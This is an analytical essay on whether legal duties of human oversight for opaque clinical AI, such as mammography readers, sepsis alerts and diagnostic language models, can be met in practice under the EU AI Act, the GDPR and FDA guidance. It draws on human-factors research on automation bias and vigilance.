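# Can Legal Requirements for Human Oversight of Opaque Clinical AI Be Met in Practice?

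## Opaque clinical models and the people who must oversee them

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, laboratory results or a written history, and returns a finding, a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis. It relies on a model, which is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to many earlier examples. Hospitals use such models to read mammograms, warn staff about patients who are getting worse and help doctors think through difficult cases. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how the model gets from input to output, because it is too complex or because its maker keeps it secret.

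Laws in Europe, the United States and Britain require or presume human oversight of opaque clinical models. This means that a person monitors the system in use and can disregard, change or stop what it does. In a hospital, the overseer is usually a clinician with many other things to do, and her chance of noticing a wrong output depends a good deal on what the software shows her.

### Three kinds of model

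Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical, searches mammograms for signs of breast cancer. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) studied its use by ten radiologists reading screening mammograms at their own American hospital system. The software takes X-ray views of both breasts and gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 98, which it classes as low (up to 42), intermediate (43 to 74) or elevated (75 and above). It also places up to two marks on each view, using diamonds for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and circles for suspicious soft tissue. The radiologist sees the images and this output, and she alone decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

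The radiologist cannot see why the software marked a patch of tissue, or how much an elevated result should worry her about a particular woman. Among women with no earlier breast procedure, 13.6% of elevated results were cancer, compared with 5.5% among women who had had breast surgery and 4.9% among those with a marker clip from an earlier biopsy. The software showed the same category for all of them. Its marks can also mislead. Ambinder and colleagues reviewed ten cancers that were found after a negative screen even though the software had rated the examination intermediate or elevated. In seven of the ten, it had marked a different part of the breast.

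The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health-records company Epic, runs in the background and uses data in a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the estimate is high enough, the clinician gets an alert, but she cannot see how often such alerts are right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, reports that hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model before anyone evaluated it independently. When outside researchers did so, on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Its "area under the curve" was 0.63, which means that, given a random patient who developed sepsis and a random patient who did not, the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with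 50% by chance. Clinicians had worked with the model without recognising these problems because, according to Sánchez, alerts reach them one patient at a time.

The remaining example is a large language model. A physician types in the patient's complaint, history and test results in ordinary words, and the model replies with a few paragraphs that name likely diagnoses and argue for them. Much of the early research used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced, but the exchange still takes this form. The argument is fluent, but the physician cannot see whether it reflects how the model arrived at its answer, or which of its statements have no basis in fact. *Black Box Warning*, an early discussion of such models as advisers on infectious diseases, argued that users easily overlook fabricated statements because they tend to defer to automated aids.

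Checking a proposed diagnosis takes a clinician far more work than checking a marked mammogram. A radiologist can look at the spot the tool has circled, but Sánchez argues that a physician checking a diagnosis must do much the same reasoning as she would have done to reach one herself. He offers this as a hypothesis about why the two kinds of tool have had such different results, and nobody has tested it directly.

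### Complexity and secrecy

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the source of the usual division of opaque models into functions "too complicated for any human to comprehend" and proprietary ones. Neural networks, which underlie both modern image readers and language models, are opaque because they are complex. They turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic with a very large number of fitted values, and a clinician who could see every value still would not know why the software circled one shadow and ignored another. A proprietary model can be opaque even if it is simple. A sepsis score could rest on a formula short enough to print on a single page, but it would still be opaque to the nurse if the company did not publish the formula.

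One product can be opaque in both ways. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, and notes that its detailed training data are proprietary. According to *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, a newer version scores each suspicious region, and a proprietary look-up table converts the highest score into one for the whole examination. A look-up table is very simple software, but the radiologist does not understand this one because she has no access to it.

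A publicly available model can still be hard to understand. *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Detection and Short-Term Breast Cancer Risk Models* compares two publicly available mammography models with two versions of Transpara, a commercial product. The developers of the public models trained them in "a fully black-box manner", straight from image to prediction. The Transpara models first pick out features that mean something to a radiologist and then combine them, so the secret product is easier to follow in one respect. A legal duty to disclose can therefore end a model's secrecy without making the model less complex.

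Some useful information is missing simply because the display leaves it out. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, imagines a bone marrow cell to which a model assigns a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and a 48% probability of being a different cell type. By convention, the software reports only the likelier type and omits the probability, a simple number already in the system. The pathologist reads "plasma cell" without learning how close the call was, even though the share of plasma cells helps determine whether a patient has multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and starts chemotherapy.

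### How people go wrong with automation

Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, studied operators supervising automatic equipment long before hospitals bought AI. Most of their research on over-reliance concerned aviation and industrial process control, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). Three concepts from human factors recur in the debate about clinical oversight.

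Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. A person makes a commission error when she follows a wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software circled an old surgical scar. She makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when no sepsis alert appears and a nurse does not look again at a patient whose blood pressure is falling. Lyell and colleagues describe the underlying habit as substituting the alert for one's own search for information. They also note that in some experiments people made commission errors even though they had looked at all the evidence they needed. A log of the pages a doctor opened is therefore poor proof that she weighed what was on them.

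*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that illustrates both errors. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. The aid stayed silent on six of 100 events, and its users missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and users followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. Automation can therefore raise average performance while lowering it in the cases where the automation fails, which are the cases an overseer is there to catch.

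Vigilance is sustained attention to rare signals over a long period. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study it in the 1940s to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial and reported its occasional irregular jumps. They consistently missed more jumps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, notes that a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance helped in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Clinical work also involves many signals that are rare. In the reference group that Ambinder and colleagues studied, about 8.5 in every 1,000 screened women had cancer, and mammograms on which the software is wrong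 about a cancer are rarer still.

Ward conditions make this worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reports that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. An overseer who is also treating patients has such competing tasks for most of the day.

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. People can rely on a system too much or too little. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe pilots who left the autopilot in charge as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See distinguish the average level of trust from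 its resolution, which is how finely trust follows changes in the system's capability. The mammography figures show why resolution matters. A radiologist who treats every elevated result as having about a one-in-eight chance of being cancer may be close to right on average, but she will still rely on the software too much whenever the patient has had surgery.

Researchers seldom measure whether clinicians rely on the right AI outputs. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Fifty-seven of them measured trust, and 41 of those did so mainly by asking the clinicians how they felt about the system. Trust measured this way is an attitude, and the amount a doctor reports does not show whether she relies on the right outputs.

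### Approving, watching and reviewing

Oversight covers several jobs. In one, the software offers its output and a clinician decides each case before anything happens to the patient. Radiologists who use Transpara as an adviser work this way, as do doctors who sign off notes that a language model has drafted.

In another kind of oversight, a person watches a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. Staff respond to a sepsis model's alerts but don't approve each patient's score, so if the model fails without raising an alert, they have nothing to respond to. A single product can involve both kinds of oversight. According to Lund University, the software in MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, sorted mammograms by risk score before radiologists read them and also marked suspicious findings. Two radiologists read the high-risk examinations and one read the rest,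 whereas standard practice is two for every woman.

The remaining job is to review results in aggregate, by comparing a model's outputs with what happened to hundreds or thousands of patients. Researchers used this kind of review to expose the weakness of the sepsis model and to discover bias in a commercial program that selected patients for extra care. Sánchez recounts the audit of the commercial program, which covered 49,618 people. The program used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program selected too few Black patients. A doctor could not have noticed this from one patient's score. For some systems, aggregate review is the only oversight left. Sánchez describes a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without any specialist checking its reading at the time.

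These jobs require different people and fail in different ways. The main threat to a clinician who approves cases one by one is automation bias, while for a person who monitors a system that is nearly always right, it is declining vigilance. Aggregate review depends less on any one person's alertness, but it needs outcome data and someone with the time and skill to analyse them, and its findings come too late to help the patients who supplied the data. A rule that requires only "human oversight" does not specify which of these jobs a hospital must staff.

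### What it would mean to meet the duty

A hospital can meet a duty of oversight in three senses. It meets the duty on paper when it has named and trained an overseer, given her a way to reject the output or stop the system, and kept a record of her signature. It meets the duty as a capability when she notices and corrects wrong outputs under her actual working conditions. It meets the duty in effect when patients come to less harm because she is there.

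We can measure an overseer's capability with two numbers. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the overseer corrects. The false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer replaces with a wrong decision. Either number alone is misleading, since a doctor who distrusted every output would correct many errors but also reject a lot of sound advice.

Oversight can exist in one of the three senses without existing in the others. Gitau worries about a pathologist who is "nominally in the loop" but has lost the skill to catch the software's mistakes after years of leaving routine cells to it. Her laboratory's paperwork would still be in order. An overseer might also catch a respectable share of errors and still not benefit patients, if her false overrides do as much harm as her catches prevent.

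Patients can also benefit when the overseer has caught few errors. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and radiologists without it found 5.0. This is good evidence for the combination, but it does not show how many of the software's errors the radiologists corrected, because the trial compared radiologists with and without the software. Measuring the overseer's contribution requires comparing the pair with the same model working alone. Strong and colleagues counted 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, of which 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. Data on patient outcomes are scarcer. Of the 26 studies in their review that dealt with treatment decisions, four judged the collaboration by patients' clinical outcomes.

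## What European law requires of human oversight

The European Union's main rules on overseeing clinical AI are in the AI Act, adopted in June 2024. The Act places most of its demands on "high-risk" systems and divides them between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops or commissions the system and markets it under its own name. The deployer, which in health care is usually a hospital, uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it, Article 13 covers the information that comes with it, and Article 26 sets out what the hospital must then do. None of these articles applies to clinical systems yet. Legislators postponed them in July 2026 and are now deciding whether to exempt medical devices altogether.

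### Which medical systems are high-risk

Most clinical AI is high-risk under the Act because it is a medical device. Annex I of the Act lists EU product-safety laws, including the Medical Devices Regulation and a parallel regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood). AI software is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. For devices, the assessors are called "notified bodies", and most are private companies. Whether a device needs one depends on its risk class, which runs from class I (low) to class III (high). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or above, where the manufacturer must involve a notified body. A mammogram reader or a sepsis model sold in Europe would therefore normally be high-risk.

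Software counts as a medical device only if its maker states a medical purpose for it. A general-purpose language model offered without such a purpose is not a device, even if a physician chooses to consult it. But a hospital that turns the model into a diagnostic tool may become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act and take on the provider's duties.

Annex III provides another route. It lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring, triaging emergency patients and dispatching ambulances. A program that ranks emergency department patients by urgency is on this list whether or not a notified body has to assess it.

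Article 6(3) gives Annex III systems an exception that devices lack. A provider can declare its system not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the provider makes this judgment itself, before launch, and that people may over-rely even on software meant only to support them. Triage programs probably cannot use the exception, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile individuals as high-risk, and estimating a patient's urgency from her health data is likely to count as profiling.

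### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 sets a general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. It then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", so an ability may need more support in one product than in another.

The overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, meaning what it does well and badly. The Act does not require an understanding of the system's internal calculations, so it does not ban opaque models. A radiologist could meet this standard without knowing why Transpara circled a shadow, provided she knew that an elevated result means much less in a woman who has had breast surgery.

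The overseer must also be able to monitor the system's operation and detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A clinician who sees one patient at a time can seldom do this, as experience with the Epic sepsis model showed. But the overseer need not be the treating clinician, so a hospital could give this task to someone who reviews results across many patients.

The next ability is to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 emphasizes this for systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, which include nearly all software that advises clinicians. The wording covers awareness of the bias but does not mention resisting it.

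Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. Some improvements are easy to make, and in Gitau's bone marrow example the provider could display the probability. If nobody can reconstruct how a neural network reached its answer, the word "available" suggests that the provider need not supply an explanation.

The overseer must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act gives no guidance on when to do so. In medicine, reversing an output does not always undo its effects. If a triage program ranks a patient too low and a nurse moves him up the queue an hour later, his care has still been delayed.

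Finally, someone must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a button or a similar procedure. This is easy when the software only advises, because the radiologist can read the images without it, but harder once a clinic has reorganised its work around the software. If a screening programme that assigns readers by risk score, as in the MASAI trial, switched the software off, it would need two radiologists for every mammogram and might no longer employ enough of them.

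### What the hospital receives and what it must supply

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that create risks and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures.

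Such instructions would provide some of the information that was missing for the mammography and sepsis models. A hospital would know from the start what accuracy to expect, and might learn that the software's results are less reliable after surgery. But the figures come from the provider's own testing, so they could look good even if the model does worse on a particular hospital's patients. The hospital also receives this information in a document, and Article 13 does not require the software to show it at the moment of decision. The document could describe the problem with surgical patients while the radiologist sees the same word, "elevated", for everyone. The provider does not have to publish the model either, so a proprietary look-up table can stay secret as long as the hospital has what it needs to use the result.

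Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities.

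The requirements for "authority" and "support" could be demanding. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to change a triage category has no useful authority over the triage program, and support could reasonably include time to think. But the Act doesn't specify how many cases an overseer may handle or how much time she should have for each, and Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out the oversight measures.

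### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

Legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names only automation bias, but they point out that people are also prone to algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

Their main objection is that the awareness duty in Article 14 falls on the provider, while Article 26 does not mention bias. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task difficulty, accountability for decisions, and screen design. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls most of the other factors, and any bias will occur among its staff. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading the two articles together, so that the "necessary" training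 and support would include whatever the hospital can do to make overseers aware of automation bias. They present this reading as plausible, not as settled law.

Other parts of the Act narrow this mismatch. Article 14 allows a provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, Article 13 requires the instructions to describe them, and Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow the instructions. A provider could therefore write regular breaks or a maximum reading speed into the instructions. But it has no motive to do so, because every such condition makes the product more expensive to use. A hospital might also argue that staffing is its own decision.

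A provider is more likely to do too little, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that companies will treat the duty as one of notification and just add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual. They also describe the opposite danger, that a provider trying to show that overseers do not defer to its software might design it to encourage disagreement. The hospital and its patients would then be worse off when clinicians rejected sound advice.

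They suggest that the Act may not mention other biases because legislators would rather have doctors wrongly reject an AI's output than wrongly accept it, since rejection at least leaves the decision to a human. The Act's silence is weak evidence of such a choice. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a doctor who overrides a correct cancer warning creates such a risk. An overseer who interprets outputs "correctly" would avoid both kinds of error.

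The duty is also hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, which courts usually infer from a person's conduct, as they do with criminal intent. Suppose a radiologist sees a low risk score and dismisses a shadow that turns out to be cancer. She may have deferred to the software, or she may have missed the cancer as radiologists sometimes do without software. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a single decision will rarely show bias. An investigator needs many decisions, preferably compared with similar decisions made without the system.

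An experiment that re-created the working conditions would supply that comparison, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect it to be too expensive in most legal cases. Courts also have no standard test for automation bias to rely on. Psychologists still dispute how well even the best-known test of unconscious social bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts what people do. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable proof. A psychologist would review what the hospital told its overseers and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention. Time stamps can reveal that a doctor approved reports faster than anyone could read them, but they are much less useful for clearing a doctor who took her time, because she may have looked at the evidence without weighing it.

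Proving bias also requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but an overseer might still reasonably judge so small a difference to be fair. In cancer screening, the right answer usually becomes known, although it can take years. A hospital checking whether its triage program treats two groups of patients fairly would face a problem more like the employer's, and it would also have to consider that one group might really be sicker.

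### Whether "effective" oversight has to work

Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that a provider has done its duty once it has enabled overseers to be aware of automation bias, whether or not this affects their thinking. They argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement becomes meaningless if nobody assesses whether the measures achieved anything. They add that the occurrence of automation bias could serve as evidence that the responsible party had failed.

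The Act's text supports the provider's argument more than they acknowledge. It requires that overseers be "enabled" to do the things it lists, and that people *can* effectively oversee the system. Article 26 lists what the hospital must put in place but sets no level of performance. Legislators wrote no rule for medicine like the one for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as a face, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

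The 2026 amendments are ambiguous on this point. The original Article 4 required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), organisations now only have to take measures that support literacy, without having to achieve a specific outcome. This looks like a move away from judging organisations by results. But legislators kept the stricter requirement for competent and trained overseers in Article 26(2), which suggests that they still expect more oversight of high-risk systems.

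Laux and Ruschemeier's own account of what causes automation bias also weakens the inference from a biased decision to a breach. If tiredness and workload contribute to the bias, it can occur in a hospital even when the supplier designed the software well, so a biased decision does not by itself show who was at fault.

Even so, a warning in the manual cannot be enough. Whether people can effectively oversee a product is a question of fact about that product and its intended users. If trained radiologists working at a normal pace accept nearly all of its wrong marks, they cannot effectively oversee it, however clearly the manual describes automation bias. An assessor could test this with a group of users before the product goes on sale, without having to establish what any of them was thinking.

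The most natural reading therefore lies between the two positions. On this reading, the provider must show that suitable people can catch the system's errors under realistic conditions, and the hospital must supply those people and conditions. Neither has to guarantee that the overseer will catch a particular error or prove that patients did better because of the oversight. No court has ruled on the question because the articles do not yet apply, and the technical standards still being prepared could move practice toward either position.

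### When the duties begin

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. Lewis Silkin explain that the rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

Emergency triage software will thus come under the oversight rules eight months before software that reads mammograms. According to IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary from a Portuguese innovation institute, certain medical devices may also fall under Annex III and so face the earlier date. A triage program that estimates how ill a patient is could well be one of them.

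The dates matter less for software that hospitals already use. The Act as adopted in 2024 exempts systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by a final deadline. A private clinic that buys an image reader in 2027 could go on using it outside these rules as long as its design never changes significantly.

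### The dispute over medical devices

Medical devices may never come under these articles. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, which currently includes medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few provisions of the Act apply, and any detailed requirements for AI have to come through the law on the product itself. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a broad reform of device law, would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. The Commission argues that applying the Act and device law in parallel could create overlaps and stifle innovation. It did not carry out an impact assessment because it considered one unnecessary for a set of targeted simplifications.

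The move would leave a gap, because the Medical Devices Regulation does not itself require human oversight. It does require manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking into account the intended users' training and workplace, and a strict regulator might treat over-reliance on software as such an error. But it has no equivalent of the list of abilities in Article 14 or the hospital's duties in Article 26.

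The Commission proposes to fill the gap later and only in part. It "may" lay down AI requirements for devices "where needed", taking into account those in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Articles 13 and 14. The hospital's duty to appoint competent and supported overseers is in Article 26, which belongs to Section 3, and the proposal does not mention that section in this connection. The duty could therefore disappear for most clinical AI even if the Commission used its power quickly and copied Section 2 in full.

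The same reform would put some software in a lower risk class. A program that dropped to class I and no longer needed a notified body would not count as high-risk under the product route, regardless of which section of Annex I listed medical devices.

MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, favours the move. Its fullest case is in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* (Olbrechts, 2026), which defends a similar change that the European Parliament backed during the Omnibus negotiations. Olbrechts, a director at the association, argues that the risk to a patient is inseparable from the device and that the same experts should assess both. A company that makes software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already prove that the software is clinically valid and monitor its performance after sale, and he sees no safety benefit in a separate procedure for the AI component.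 He wants to keep the requirements for human oversight and write them into device law, drawing on Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. He concedes that the change could create a period when neither set of rules clearly applies to devices already being used to treat patients.

In Health Action International's March 2026 briefing *Medical AI at Risk*, three legal researchers make the case against. They object that the safeguards would depend on future legal acts with no guaranteed date or scope. They also stress that many risks arise when clinicians use a device, long after its approval, while device law concentrates on manufacturers. They argue that without duties on hospitals, clinicians would lack clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. They deny that the present arrangement creates two parallel procedures, because the Act lets manufacturers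 show compliance within the existing device assessment.

The critics are right that one assessment can cover both laws, but manufacturers still have to pay to meet two sets of requirements. For human oversight, the hospital's duties matter more than the number of procedures. Olbrechts would answer part of the objection by including Section 3, but the Commission promises less in its text than he asks for. It is also unclear how a regulation aimed mainly at manufacturers would make a hospital give its radiologists enough time.

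MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the Omnibus negotiators agreed on 7 May to keep medical devices under the Act's high-risk requirements, as the Council of national governments wanted, but to exempt industrial AI. This was a setback for the device industry, and the association then called the reform of device law "the critical vehicle" for its aims.

Governments were more receptive there. According to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, several national delegations supported a single framework for AI devices, and some wanted to expand the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements. But delegations also questioned several other new powers the reform would give the Commission to change requirements by itself, and any safeguards for AI would depend on powers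 of this kind.

On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's public health committee voted on its version of the reform. *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes. The same day TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The move to Section B therefore probably survived the vote, perhaps with conditions. TÜV-Verband has a financial interest in the matter because some of its members earn fees as notified bodies.

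The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December. In *Medizinprodukte*, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the position but criticised what it sees as lower safety requirements for AI. Neither position is law. As of June, the full Parliament aimed to vote early in 2027, after which it must agree on a final text with the Council. Unless they change the Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

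### Scores that a human merely follows

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. Such decisions can use health data only if the patient has given explicit consent or a law allows the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. Hospitals usually avoid the rule by having a clinician make the final decision.

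The Court of Justice of the European Union made that solution less secure in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did, denied making any decision.

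Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a hospital can comply with the AI Act and still breach Article 22. The hospital might have a well-designed system and an overseer who knows about automation bias and has full power to disagree with the score. But if in practice she relies on the score alone, the decision may still count as automated. The hospital would normally be responsible for the breach because it controls how staff use the patient's data, and the provider usually does not.

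Emergency triage is the clearest medical parallel. If nurses follow a program's ranking nearly every time, and a low rank can leave a seriously ill patient waiting for hours, there is a strong argument that the ranking is the decision. The argument is weaker for a radiologist who studies the images and uses the software's marks as a second opinion.

The comparison with SCHUFA is limited because that case involved two organisations, each with half of what the applicant needed, whereas a hospital that runs its own triage software holds the score and makes the decision. An opaque model recreates part of the problem, however, because the hospital may be unable to explain the score.

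It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a person has really decided, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible to prove. A nurse who agrees with an accurate triage program 98 times in 100 may have assessed every patient and found that the program was nearly always right. Another nurse may reach the same figure by clicking "accept" unless something looks odd. An observer could tell the two apart only from cases in which the program was wrong.

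## What American and British law requires

American federal law has no general duty of human oversight like the one in Article 14. Under federal law, a clinician's ability to check software is instead a reason not to regulate it. But several states require a licensed professional to make or review certain decisions. Britain, like the EU, regulates automated decisions through privacy law. Since February 2026, the British test has been whether a person was meaningfully involved.

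### The exemption for software that a clinician can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include software for diagnosing or treating disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
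2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support health professionals, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about an individual patient.

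Software that analyses images cannot be exempt from device status under the criteria, so Transpara, which reads mammograms, would be a device even if every radiologist understood it perfectly. The independent-review criterion matters most for software that works from written records and test results, including many risk scores and language models.

This criterion concerns the purpose of the software, so it does not depend on how any particular clinician behaves. An exempt program does not become a device even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. Congress did not say how much reliance counts as "primary".

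### What software makers should disclose

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January, explains how a maker can satisfy the independent-review criterion. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another method that meets the statute.

The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the product's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for. They should also list the medical information the software needs, explain how to obtain it and why it is relevant, and describe in plain language how the maker developed and tested the algorithm. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the data represent their patients, and for which groups the software's performance is poor or unknown.

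The FDA wants the output itself to give relevant facts about the patient and flag problems such as missing or corrupted data. This puts some information closer to the decision than Article 13 of the EU's AI Act does. The FDA also wants makers to put the most useful information first and avoid overloading the reader. It says some developers may need to run usability tests to find out whether they meet the criterion, but it does not say what result would be good enough.

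The guidance defines automation bias much as human-factors researchers do, including errors of both commission and omission. According to the guidance, the bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the independent-review criterion, no matter how much its maker discloses.

The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls this point controversial because physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and the FDA's only citation for its concern is a 2004 aerospace paper. That citation is weak support, but the FDA's conclusion hardly depends on it, since a nurse who must act within minutes cannot study a validation report, whether or not she is prone to automation bias.

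The argument applies equally to a clinician who lacks time because she has too many patients. In the FDA guidance's examples of exempt software, the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the evidence. But the hospital, not the software maker who describes this user, decides how many patients she sees.

### What changed from 2022

The previous guidance, from 2022, treated software that gave a single recommendation as a device, so developers had to list several options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not changed its reading of the statute or explained how developers should establish that only one option is appropriate. Another firm, Cooley,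 says risk scores, which the 2022 guidance seemed to rule out, can now qualify for this non-enforcement policy.

The FDA also changed its reason for objecting to time-critical software. In 2022 it argued that such software did more than support or recommend. It now argues that the software leaves no time for review. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, the 6 January text still contained some of the old wording, which the FDA deleted on 29 January. Both arguments have the same practical result, and Covington note that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

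### An opaque risk score, step by step

Suppose a company sells a neural network that uses a patient's electronic record to estimate her chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next five years. A doctor sees "18%" during a routine appointment.

The first check is on the network's inputs, which are the patient's weight, smoking history, laboratory results and blood pressure readings from past appointments. The FDA generally treats single measurements of this kind as medical information, so the score passes. It would fail if the network also analysed an electrocardiogram trace, which is a pattern from a monitoring device.

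Each input must also have an accepted connection to the patient's care. In a similar example, the FDA says that a cardiovascular score remains a device if it uses genetic variants whose relevance nobody has established. A network that had found a useful but unexplained correlation in the record could fail this requirement. We will assume that the company has left out such inputs.

An output consisting of a single percentage would have been a problem under the 2022 guidance, but the FDA now tolerates such scores if they meet the remaining criteria. It would not tolerate a prediction for the next 24 hours.

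This score fails the independent-review criterion. Its label gives its purpose, its intended patients, and the network's training data, which were 100,000 cases from ten hospitals. The FDA considers a very similar label in its example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and the rest of the patient's record. It finds that the clinician cannot tell which information the software considered, has too little detail about the development and validation data to judge whether the results apply to her patients, and does not know which variables most influenced the recommendation. The doctor looking at "18%" lacks the same information, so the heart score is a device.

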